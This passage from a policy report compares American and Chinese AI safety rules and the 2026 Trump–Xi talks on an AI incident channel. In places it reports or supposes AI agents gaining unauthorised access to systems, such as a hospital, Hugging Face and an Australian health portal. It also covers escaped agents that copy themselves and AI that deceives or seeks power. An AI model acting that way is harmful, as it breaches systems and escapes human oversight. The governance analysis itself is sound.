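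The two sets of sources also differed. About 85 percent of the American passages came from the executive branch, notably Biden's order, while nearly half of the Chinese passages came from companies. Some of the measured overlap was therefore between a president's order and a white paper from Tencent or Alibaba. The researchers acknowledge that Trump had revoked the order by the time the study appeared.

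Two requirements in the same document can differ greatly in how enforceable they are. In its 2024 security requirements for generative AI, the standards committee TC260 told providers to treat "with caution" any model able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. It also told them to suspend a user who entered prohibited material three times in a row, or five times in a day. Wasil and Durgin quote both passages. A count of topics would include loss of control and censorship once each, but an inspector could enforce only the rule on suspending users.

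### The risks that each country now names

The risks named in the two countries' documents have become more similar since early 2024. TC260 had briefly mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a draft of those requirements, then removed the reference. But the first version of its governance framework, in September 2024, warned that AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the second version expanded on this a year later. In the United States, California's SB 53 was the first of the state frontier bills to add loss of control, followed by New York's and Illinois's, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares the state bills with European and industry rules. Each country thus adopted a concern that had been more prominent in the other's documents, or at least in speeches by the other's experts.

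TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns in its preface of automated cyberattacks and of AI that improves itself at an accelerating pace, perhaps beyond human foresight and control. According to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, the framework also recognises that advanced AI might obtain resources, replicate and seek power.

Its long appendix on AI agents also advises companies to give each agent an identity and only the permissions it needs, have a person approve high-risk actions, and cancel the agent's credentials when they retire it. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, compares these measures to a personnel system for software.

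According to the same commentary, much of the Chinese list has no American counterpart. TC260 includes threats to the state's ideology, "cognitive warfare" and damage to cultural diversity. It also classes foreign export controls that disrupt China's supply chain as a safety risk inherent in AI, so American negotiators who accepted the whole list would be agreeing that their own chip policy is an AI safety risk.

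None of this binds developers. The official notice in Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) describes the framework's purpose as building consensus and improving people's ability to handle risks. TC260 calls promoting innovation the "first priority" in its opening principles.

### What developers must actually do

China imposes different compulsory duties, which Caixin Global describes as a layered system of filings, safety assessments, content labels and ethical reviews. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the American think tank New America (not David Sacks, who advises Trump), writes in *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين* that the review before release is mainly a censorship check. According to Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, officials began building a state-led benchmark for large models in July 2026 that covers ordinary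 product faults, mainly data leaks and false answers.

China's July 2026 rules on humanlike AI are binding and strict, and they led several large companies to shut down their custom characters. Sacks explains that the rules cover companion chatbots that might lead a user to self-harm or suicide. Many American states also regulate chatbots to protect children and mental health. This may be the clearest case of binding rules in the two countries converging, but it concerns harm to individual users, not weapons or rogue agents.

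China's May 2026 measures on agents come closer to addressing frontier AI. They list "operational loss of control" as a risk and state that users should know about an agent's autonomous decisions and keep the final say, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard. The 2025 emergency plan directs officials to prepare for AI incidents but includes no test for developers to run.

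American state laws are narrower but require more on severe harms. Under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, a developer must write and publish a safety plan (with trade secrets removed if necessary), assess what its models could do, and reduce the risks it finds. All three laws cover attacks that kill more than about 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

California's and New York's frontier AI laws apply to few companies. The main duties in California's SB 53 fall on developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue whose models used more than 10²⁶ operations in training, and New York adopted the same test. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that only three models exceeded the computing threshold, although developers often don't disclose their training figures. SB 53 would probably not cover a Chinese open-weight model a few months behind the frontier,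 even if thousands of Californians had downloaded it.

The table compares the main duties. "States" means California, New York and Illinois.

| | China | States | Federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Named in voluntary framework; ban on exporting attack tools in draft | Named in all three laws | Classified test, but developers choose whether to submit models |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Named in voluntary framework | Named in all three laws | Voluntary testing and the White House Accord |
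| Loss of control | Measures on agents; compulsory standard in draft | Named in all three laws | Accord's pledge to stop unintended hacking |
| Testing before release | Compulsory for public services, mostly on content | Developers assess severe risks under their own plans | Up to 30 days, voluntary |
| Reporting incidents | Serious cybersecurity incidents, to the authorities | Within 15 days in California and Illinois, 72 hours in New York; sooner if lives are in danger | No general duty |
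| Outside audits | State-backed testing; no general duty to hire an auditor for severe risks | Compulsory in Illinois; in the others, developers disclose whether they used one | Promised in the Accord |
| Penalties | Officials can hold up a launch; courts can award damages | Civil fines | None for refusing a test |
| Open weights | Export licences in draft, automatic for some open releases | Publication allowed | Publication allowed |

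Even US states disagree on whether to require outside audits. According to CSIS, legislators in California and New York put an audit requirement in their bills, then removed it after industry objected. Illinois kept it. European negotiators had a similar dispute and settled on a voluntary code that requires outside evaluation unless the model resembles one already judged safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. Chinese documents from 2024 treated third-party evaluators mainly as a convenience for companies that lacked their own testers. Anthropic wants independent monitors inside AI companies, which China has not proposed.

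Penalties differ more than the table suggests. California's statute caps the fine at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to be covered. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows fines of up to $3 million for a repeat offence. A large lab might fear bad publicity more than either fine. In China the serious penalty is delay, since a public chatbot has to get through the CAC's process, which regulators have had three years to practise.

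China's Supreme People's Court found in September that producers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for injuries and property damage, according to Sacks. Scholars with government links want to go further and make AI providers prove they were not responsible.

### Open weights

Chinese policy on open weights has changed quickly. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding frontier models to the country's list of controlled exports. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a company would need a licence to export the weights or core private technology of a model that met any of three conditions: 10²⁶ operations in training, two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) mentions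 a further condition that would narrow the rule considerably: the developer must have trained the model on "important data", meaning data whose leak might endanger national security, the economy or public safety.

Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training compute, which California's law later adopted. The US also had a rule on exporting model weights with the same threshold, but scrapped the rule in May 2025. China proposed something similar seventeen months later, and its commerce ministry says it consulted international practice in drafting its own list.

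The shared threshold of 10²⁶ operations makes no practical difference for now, because no released Chinese model had reached it by 20 October. The largest had used about a fifth of that. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, exceed two trillion parameters, so the size limit would cover more models than the compute threshold. A developer could avoid the size limit by releasing a model just under it.

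It is also unclear whether publishing weights would count as exporting them. An interim rule already requires companies to register certain transfers of the listed technologies abroad in advance, and the form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. The draft would exempt technology that is already public, and the government promises easier procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports that involve open-source AI. With automatic licences, officials would know what was leaving the country but would not stop it. The exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the draft rule becomes final.

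American states let developers publish weights. California's 2024 bill, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers to be able to shut down dangerous models and their modified copies. That is impossible once the weights are public, so the bill would have heavily burdened open releases. None of the three later laws contains this "kill switch" requirement. They do require developers to protect models against theft, but that protection is irrelevant once a developer has published the weights.

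The federal government has no general limit on publication either, but it has used export law on closed models, and its directive of 12 June cut off foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Both governments now treat an AI model as something they may stop at the border, so their policy tools have converged in this respect. Such controls could keep a dangerous model away from foreign criminals, but they do not protect people in the country that built it, and they also suit a government that wants to keep a commercial lead.

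Companies are already changing their behaviour before the Chinese draft becomes law. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic had already kept Mythos Preview from general release. Developers in both countries are therefore holding back some cyber capabilities, though those in China are doing so ahead of a proposed export ban.

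The Chinese cases warrant caution. Alibaba may also earn more from a model that competitors cannot copy, and outsiders cannot confirm that a maker removed a skill from a model without testing it. Beijing also still supports openness in general. On 3 November an official at the planning ministry said the government would keep encouraging open AI development until 2030, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*.

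### One model in both systems

Suppose a company with $3 billion in yearly revenue has trained a model with 2.5 trillion parameters, using 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The model is excellent at finding software flaws and good enough at biology to help an amateur with a pathogen. The company wants to offer a chatbot, sell an agent to businesses and publish the weights.

A company in San Francisco must publish a safety plan before it releases a frontier model. Its staff assess the model for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks and decide whether the results fall within limits the company set. Illinois also requires an outside audit. The National Security Agency may class the model as a "covered frontier model" because of its hacking ability, in which case officials ask for up to 30 days with it, but the company can refuse. If the company's own plan allows the release, it can publish the weights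 the same day without approval from any state official.

If the company were in Hangzhou, it would have to file its algorithm with the CAC and submit the results of a security assessment before opening the chatbot to the public. Most of the work would go into political questions. Testers may ask about dangerous chemicals and record whether the chatbot refuses, but no binding rule requires the company to measure how much the chatbot would actually help an amateur. The business version might not be covered by the chatbot rules, because the 2023 measures exempt products sold only to businesses, but the agent measures would still apply.

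The Hangzhou company's model also exceeds both numerical limits in the draft export rules, so the company would need a licence to sell the core technology abroad if the rules pass as they stand. Its lawyers would have to guess whether uploading the weights counts as an export. If officials decided that the product was a tool for attacking critical infrastructure, they could forbid its export.

If an agent running on a frontier model broke into a hospital's computers a month after the model's release, a US company would have to determine whether this was a "critical safety incident" under New York's and California's laws. If it was, the company would have to report it to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if patients were in imminent danger. A Chinese company would report it to the authorities as a serious cybersecurity incident. In either country,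 the public might not learn of the incident unless the hospital disclosed it.

The Chinese system is more likely to delay this model, and the American one is more likely to let outsiders see how its maker reasoned about the danger. Either system could allow the model's release despite the pathogen problem, because nobody in Hangzhou had to measure it and the company in San Francisco could measure it and still decide that the risk was acceptable.

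### Four extreme risks

The Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, is more hopeful. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) summarises the group's claim that policymakers under very different political systems have arrived at the same short list of risks: cyber escalation, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass persuasion and manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot control.

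The group also sees agreement forming on policy measures. Governments would single out models trained with roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, test them before release and require quick reports of serious incidents, perhaps within 72 hours. The group's president, Sundeep Waslekar, wants to confine these measures to the four risks so that they are not used to justify sweeping global regulation. There is precedent for starting small, since countries began cooperating on civil aviation and nuclear safety with narrow, practical steps and built the larger institutions later.

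As a claim about named risks, this is right for three of the four, but it fits persuasion badly. CSIS found that the American state bills leave out large-scale manipulation, which the European code includes. Chinese officials fear manipulation too, but they mean something different by it. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, described "cognitive warfare" with AI as a direct threat to China's political and ideological security. A rule that satisfied him would probably restrict speech that American courts protect.

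The evidence that the two countries are adopting similar policy instruments is weaker. One of GCSP's main Chinese examples of testing before release is a framework that the Shanghai AI Lab wrote with Concordia AI. The framework is serious work, but DeepSeek and Alibaba do not have to follow it. The American example is the June order, which is voluntary. The two national governments' policies on testing for severe risks before release are therefore alike mainly in that neither requires it.

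Sceptics reply that the two countries name the same risks but their binding duties differ. The current rules support this view, as SemiAnalysis found for China. Brian Tse of Concordia AI is more sympathetic to the idea of convergence and says that experts in the two countries "largely agree on AI risks". But he also sees a difference in "how risks are framed and prioritised", which matters because regulators decide what to inspect based on their priorities.

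CSIS suggests that American states and the European Union ended up with similar rules partly because the same people and companies helped shape both. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported California's 2024 bill and then chaired a group that worked on the European code. None of the nine frameworks in the CSIS comparison is Chinese, and there is no obvious example of anyone who has played a comparable part in both California and China. Chinese officials can still borrow from foreign rules, as they may have done with the compute threshold, but a number is easier to borrow than a whole system of published safety plans.

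There are signs that the gap in duties could narrow. Sacks points to a CAC-linked report on frontier risks, published in September, that a reader could easily mistake for an American or European one. It calls for evaluations before deployment and covers risks ranging from attacks on power grids to catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence.

The planning ministry's announcement on 3 November matters more because it concerns legislation. Wang Ruomeng, a senior official, said the ministry was speeding up work on laws and safety standards covering models from development to use. Developers would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, with transition periods to ease the burden. Disclosure was one of the subjects on which the two countries had least in common in 2024. Chinese developers will have to disclose roughly what California already requires if the final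 standards make them assess how much a model can help with pathogens and publish the results, but the sceptics will still be right if the standards cover only bugs and data leaks.

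## Whether shared interests have led to joint action

Two countries can write similar rules and still fail to warn each other when an AI agent escapes. Reliable warnings need joint governance, meaning commitments that governments make to each other and can hold each other to. If US and Chinese interests align, the two governments should have made some of these commitments by now, since a severe accident in either country could harm both and their officials have been meeting about AI since 2024.

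### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. The governments issued no joint statement, made no commitments, and did not hold a second round before Joe Biden left office.

That November, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in almost the same words in their official accounts. Neither wanted software to start a nuclear war, so they gave up little by agreeing, and they offered each other no way to check that the promise was kept. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report on the Shenzhen summit of November 2026, cites the pledge as a precedent for what Trump and Xi discussed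 there.

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to talks about AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, but trade took up much more of their agenda. The AI talks then became part of the trade negotiations. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip export controls were not discussed. On 24 September China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

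Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September, and each government then published its own account of the results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised another exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with another exchange "in November 2026". Otherwise the accounts match closely. Both governments describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and promise a communication channel for incidents. Xinhua, China's state news agency, gave the same account in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

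*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also claimed the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The State Council continued to use "AI". This discrepancy is a reason for care when one government announces what both have agreed, even though the name itself is unimportant.

The September commitments were therefore limited to meeting again and setting up a channel. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

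The governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In Washington on 2–3 November, defence officials followed up with the first meeting of a working group on preventing crises. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that they discussed how to exchange information quickly and that the Pentagon gave no details of any specific agreement. A memorandum is still being prepared.

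### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent, who had travelled with Trump, told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes a second version of the agreement from the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

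These are different promises. Suppose a commander approves an operation and drones then choose their own targets. This satisfies the second version, because a human was involved in launching the operation. It would probably break the first, because choosing a target is also a military decision. Centrum.cz also asks whether approving the whole operation would be enough or whether a commander would have to confirm every strike.

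China's account is more general. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to a Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). According to Centrum.cz, the Chinese foreign ministry did not mention limits on military systems.

Beijing has not contradicted Bessent, and the two accounts could describe the same conversation. But there is no joint text, so the military agreement is best treated as an oral understanding that one side has reported. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. The Lima pledge covered a much narrower decision, but both governments published it.

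| Date | Contact | What it committed the governments to | Whose account |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Talks in Geneva | Nothing | Both |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | Human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | Both |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | Talks about AI | Both |
| September 2026 | Xi's visit to Washington | Another meeting in November and a channel for incidents | Both |
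| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Human involvement in major military operations | US only; China describes "human control" in general |

### Whether the November round met

On 10 November Bessent said he hoped the dialogue would include an exchange of methods for testing models and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Later that month the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, that both governments had confirmed a meeting for 27 November, but it quoted neither of them on the date.

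By early December there was still no confirmed report that the November round had taken place. It may have been held quietly, since officials held the September session inside a larger trade meeting and announced it only days later. Until one of the governments confirms a meeting, it would be wrong to count the round as a promise kept. Trump and Xi expect to see each other again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.

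### How an incident channel would work

An incident hotline is easier to set up than to use, because a government has to learn about an incident, decide that the other country should know, and explain it without revealing too much. Several analysts described what this would take in interviews with VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.

**Domestic reporting.** Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, says both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents. China already requires reports of serious cybersecurity incidents, but a dangerous failure inside a laboratory might not count as one. American developers report to states such as California, not to the federal government, so Washington would still have to learn of an incident before it could notify Beijing.

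An agent can copy itself in minutes, so even New York's 72-hour reporting deadline seems slow. Jay Clayton's task force is considering a federal reporting law, which would probably help the channel more than another summit would.

Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The July attack on Hugging Face would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

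A low threshold gives earlier warning but could produce so many messages that officials stop reading them closely, while a high one may mean that the first message arrives after people have died. Neither trigger clearly covers an incident in a third country. VOA reports that an OpenAI agent also breached an Australian government health portal, for example, and Beijing would have good reason to want to know that such an agent existed.

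Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks using AI. She thinks both leaders should quickly hear about any incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly important infrastructure. That suggests at least two levels of response, with specialists handling most incidents and the presidents hearing about very few.

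**Technical staff.** Triolo says the channel would probably need dedicated staff, in existing safety bodies or new ones. The obvious American candidate is CAISI, which has a small budget and no permanent head. CnAISDA has foreign contacts but no authority over developers, so China might do better to use its national computer emergency team, which helped write the AI Safety Governance Framework. The people at both ends need to know what an agent's logs look like, because a diplomat who passes on a vague message about "unusual AI activity" could easily cause more alarm than saying nothing.

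Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that whether it lasts would depend on how it protects sensitive information. To stop an escaped American agent, Chinese engineers would want to know which software flaw it was using and where it was sending data. American intelligence might also use that flaw, and the agent's behaviour would show how capable an unreleased model was. Beijing would face the same problem if an agent escaped from a Chinese developer. The two sides could agree in advance on a short form that lists the addresses involved, the systems at risk and how to block the agent, but leaves out how the developer built the model.

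### When silence looks like guilt

A warning is useful partly because it helps the other government tell an accident from an attack. How much it helps depends on domestic reporting, as an example with invented numbers illustrates.

Suppose an American AI agent shuts down a hospital in Shanghai, and Beijing at first thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Washington ordered it. After a real accident, Washington would send a warning 80 percent of the time. After a deliberate attack, it would send a false one 30 percent of the time, to make the attack look like an accident. If Beijing receives a warning, the chance that it was an attack is

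(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.15 / 0.55 ≈ 27 percent.

If no warning comes, the chance is

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.35 / 0.45 ≈ 78 percent.

So a warning through the channel calms Beijing, and silence alarms it. Suppose American companies report so poorly that Washington learns of only half of these accidents in time and warns Beijing about only 40 percent of the total. If Beijing knows this, the channel has little effect on its suspicion, which falls only to 43 percent after a warning and rises only to 54 percent after silence.

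The dangerous case is when Beijing wrongly believes that American reporting is good. Washington would then stay silent after 60 percent of real accidents because nobody had told it about them, and each time Beijing would think an attack was 78 percent likely. A channel set up before both governments have working reporting systems could therefore make a crisis worse. The governments can reduce this risk by telling each other honestly how they learn about incidents and how often they expect to miss one. They could do this at the next meeting without revealing anything about a model.

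### Chip controls in the same week

Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule that increased scrutiny of processor exports to several countries and restricted Chinese companies' remote use of AI chips in foreign data centres. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Beijing resents the restrictions, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department helped write them, is also in charge of building trust with Beijing on AI.

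US officials were divided over enforcement. The week before the summit, Bessent pointed to the Commerce Department's failure to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre operator suspected of diverting restricted Nvidia chips to China. He later played down any split with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and said everyone was following Trump's instructions. At a congressional hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips.

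The controls still allow Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, the H200, under licence, but Bessent said they had ordered few because China wanted to build its own chips.

Beijing objected to the United States combining cooperation with restrictions even before the new rule. On 12 November a China Daily editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险*, argued that the United States was contradicting itself by promoting AI cooperation while limiting technology exports to China. On 4 December Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry warned against a "technological iron curtain" (News, *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls*, 2026). Beijing's position is awkward too, since it has proposed export controls on some of its own AI.

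The dispute has spread beyond chips. About two weeks before the planned Miami meeting, the US government told companies that doing business with China had become riskier. Mediafax's *SUA, aviz împotriva comerțului cu China* reports that the advisory cited six Chinese decrees from April and warned of prosecutions, asset seizures and bans on leaving China. The advisory imposed no sanctions.

### Do the controls help or hurt?

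Chip controls weaken trust because they make American safety proposals look self-interested. If Washington suggested a limit on the computing power used to train models, Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that it was another way of holding China back. The controls also give Beijing a reason to withhold cooperation until it gets something in return. Beijing appears to have done this at least once, judging by Julian Gewirtz's account of its coolness towards leader-level talks under Biden.

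Defenders of the controls can answer by citing Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, who says the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. If so, a wider gap might make cooperation easier. A government that no longer expected to win the race would lose less by agreeing to slow it, and the leading country would have room to offer more. This would reduce the positional loss from a joint rule described in the earlier worked example.

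But being behind may also make Beijing worry less, as Chan's and Xiaomeng Lu's explanations of its warnings both imply. If they are right, controls that widen the gap could make Beijing more willing to accept limits in principle but less interested in the dangers those limits address.

Washington first restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022. Beijing has nonetheless held talks, agreed to a channel and gone ahead with a summit three days after a new rule. The controls have not stopped the two governments from meeting, but they may still affect how much officials say in those meetings, which outsiders cannot observe.

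Keeping chips out of the AI talks is a sensible compromise for now. It lets officials discuss escaped AI agents without first settling who may buy which chips, and it fits Matt Sheehan's advice not to trade safety measures for looser chip controls. The compromise would be hard to maintain if the talks moved from sharing information to limiting models, because the main practical way to limit a model is to limit its computing power.

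### How much more is possible

McGuire also thinks the results of the September summit may be close to the most the current relationship allows, though he sees some value in dialogue to build confidence and help each government understand the risks. Events since then mostly support his view of the limits. The promise made in Shenzhen has no published text, and the November round has no confirmed result.

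McGuire's judgement is a good forecast for a period without surprises, but the limit could change if another model alarmed both governments as Anthropic's Mythos did.

Another explanation for slow progress is what the Asia Society calls the "expertise-authority gap" between the people who can test a model and the people who can give orders. Bessent and He Lifeng are on the authority side. Both have their leaders' confidence, but Bessent runs the US Treasury and He Lifeng handles trade.

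The two explanations call for different remedies. If rivalry is the obstacle, negotiators can do little except wait for better relations. Each government could start fixing an institutional obstacle now by authorizing a technical office to talk to its counterpart, which takes little enough effort to try first. If both sides appointed capable people who still exchanged nothing useful, that would suggest McGuire is right.

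Other analysts have modest hopes. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November but thought even a small agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks the most realistic goal is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system. That goal is close to Sheehan's idea of safety in parallel.

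More ambitious proposals have come from both countries. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, published in the Chinese magazine Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) suggests that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This is a good subject because the binding rules in both countries are weakest there. The Center for American Progress wants the two countries to explore slowing frontier development together.

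The Center's proposal to brief Chinese officials on the Hugging Face attack is the easiest of these ideas to carry out. The attack has already happened and OpenAI has published a technical account of it, so American officials would reveal few secrets. An agreement to slow down would be much harder, because either country could gain a great deal by secretly breaking it.

### Unofficial exchanges

Researchers have gone further than diplomats. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security in 2019. In March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing, scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao signed a statement proposing red lines. Two of these were that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, and that none should substantially help anyone design weapons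 of mass destruction.

These meetings are useful because scientists can discuss ideas that no official is ready to propose. They can also check whether Chinese and American technical terms mean the same thing. Unnoticed differences in meaning have made the two countries' safety documents look more alike than they are.

But participants cannot commit their governments. They also avoid the hardest details, because an American researcher who explained how to test a model for dangerous skills might break export law, and a Chinese researcher depends heavily on the state for money and permission. The group behind the Beijing statement agreed on more in a few days than officials have in more than two years, partly because its members did not have to carry out what they agreed to.

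### Verification

A promise needs more checking when a government has more to gain by breaking it. Sharing a warning about an escaped AI agent helps both sides, so a channel for reporting incidents can work with very little checking. A promise to limit military AI or slow down training needs more, because a government could gain an advantage by breaking it.

The Shenzhen understanding would be extremely hard to verify. A drone that waits for a person's approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a military could convert one into the other with a software update. Inspectors would need access to weapons and command systems, which neither military is likely to allow. Even with access, they would see only the software's settings on the day of their visit. The understanding could still have some effect by giving officers in each military who oppose full autonomy something to cite.

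Limits on training are somewhat easier to check because large data centres are visible from space and use enormous amounts of electricity. But Miles Brundage and Grace Werner's comparison with Cold War checks on nuclear tests is imperfect. An underground nuclear test can be detected because it shakes the ground, but satellite images cannot show whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or running a popular chatbot. Finding that out would require inspectors or tamper-resistant monitoring equipment.

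US chip controls are meant to limit Chinese computing power, but they may also make it harder to measure. Nvidia and its customers have records of where many of its chips go, though smuggling makes those records unreliable. Chinese developers are now turning to domestic chips, and Washington will know less about how many of those exist. A News reports that Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on in-house chips and that DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's.

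Testing finished models is more practical, but the United States can test Chinese models much more easily than China can test American ones. American testers can download a Chinese open-weight model and examine it without permission, as CAISI has done several times. Chinese testers cannot do this with the leading American models, which are closed, and Anthropic refused Chinese officials access to Mythos. If both governments promised to test for biological risks before release, the US government could check many of the Chinese results itself, but the Chinese government would have to trust what American companies reported.

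Beijing could reasonably ask for something in return, such as detailed test reports or supervised access for a neutral evaluator. American companies would worry about distillation and stolen secrets. The imbalance may also shrink because Alibaba has stopped publishing the weights of its best model, and China's draft export rules could lead other companies to do the same. That would be a worse way to reduce it, since each government would then know less about the other's AI.

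### Two leaders

Much of the progress in 2026 depended on Trump and Xi personally. They met three times in seven months, and nearly every commitment on AI came out of one of those meetings. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power.

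A close relationship between leaders has advantages. Trump and Xi can overrule ministries that would rather not talk, and officials have a reason to show results before the next summit. An American president who has publicly opposed "globalist regulation" can also make a quiet bargain with one rival more easily than sign a treaty.

The bargain may not survive a quarrel or a change of president. The Geneva talks lapsed after one round. The military hotline is a more worrying precedent, because Beijing suspended it in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The governments agreed in November 2023 to restore it, according to UA.News, but contacts through it remained limited. Beijing treated the line as a favour it could withdraw to show anger, and an AI incident channel would be useless if either side did that during a crisis.

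The AI dialogue is also vulnerable because it is part of the trade negotiations. Ng reports that the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If it collapses, Bessent and He Lifeng may have no regular occasion to discuss AI. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington as threats to the whole détente. Democrats are about to take control of Congress. Some of their senators want a formal agreement with Beijing on AI, but others in both parties want tougher chip controls.

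Washington and Moscow dealt with a similar problem after the Cuban missile crisis by opening a direct line in 1963. Its operators sent each other test messages every hour, even in years when their leaders were barely speaking. Trained staff ran the line as a matter of routine, so it did not depend on friendship between the leaders. In their September announcements, Washington and Beijing did not name an office to run the AI channel.
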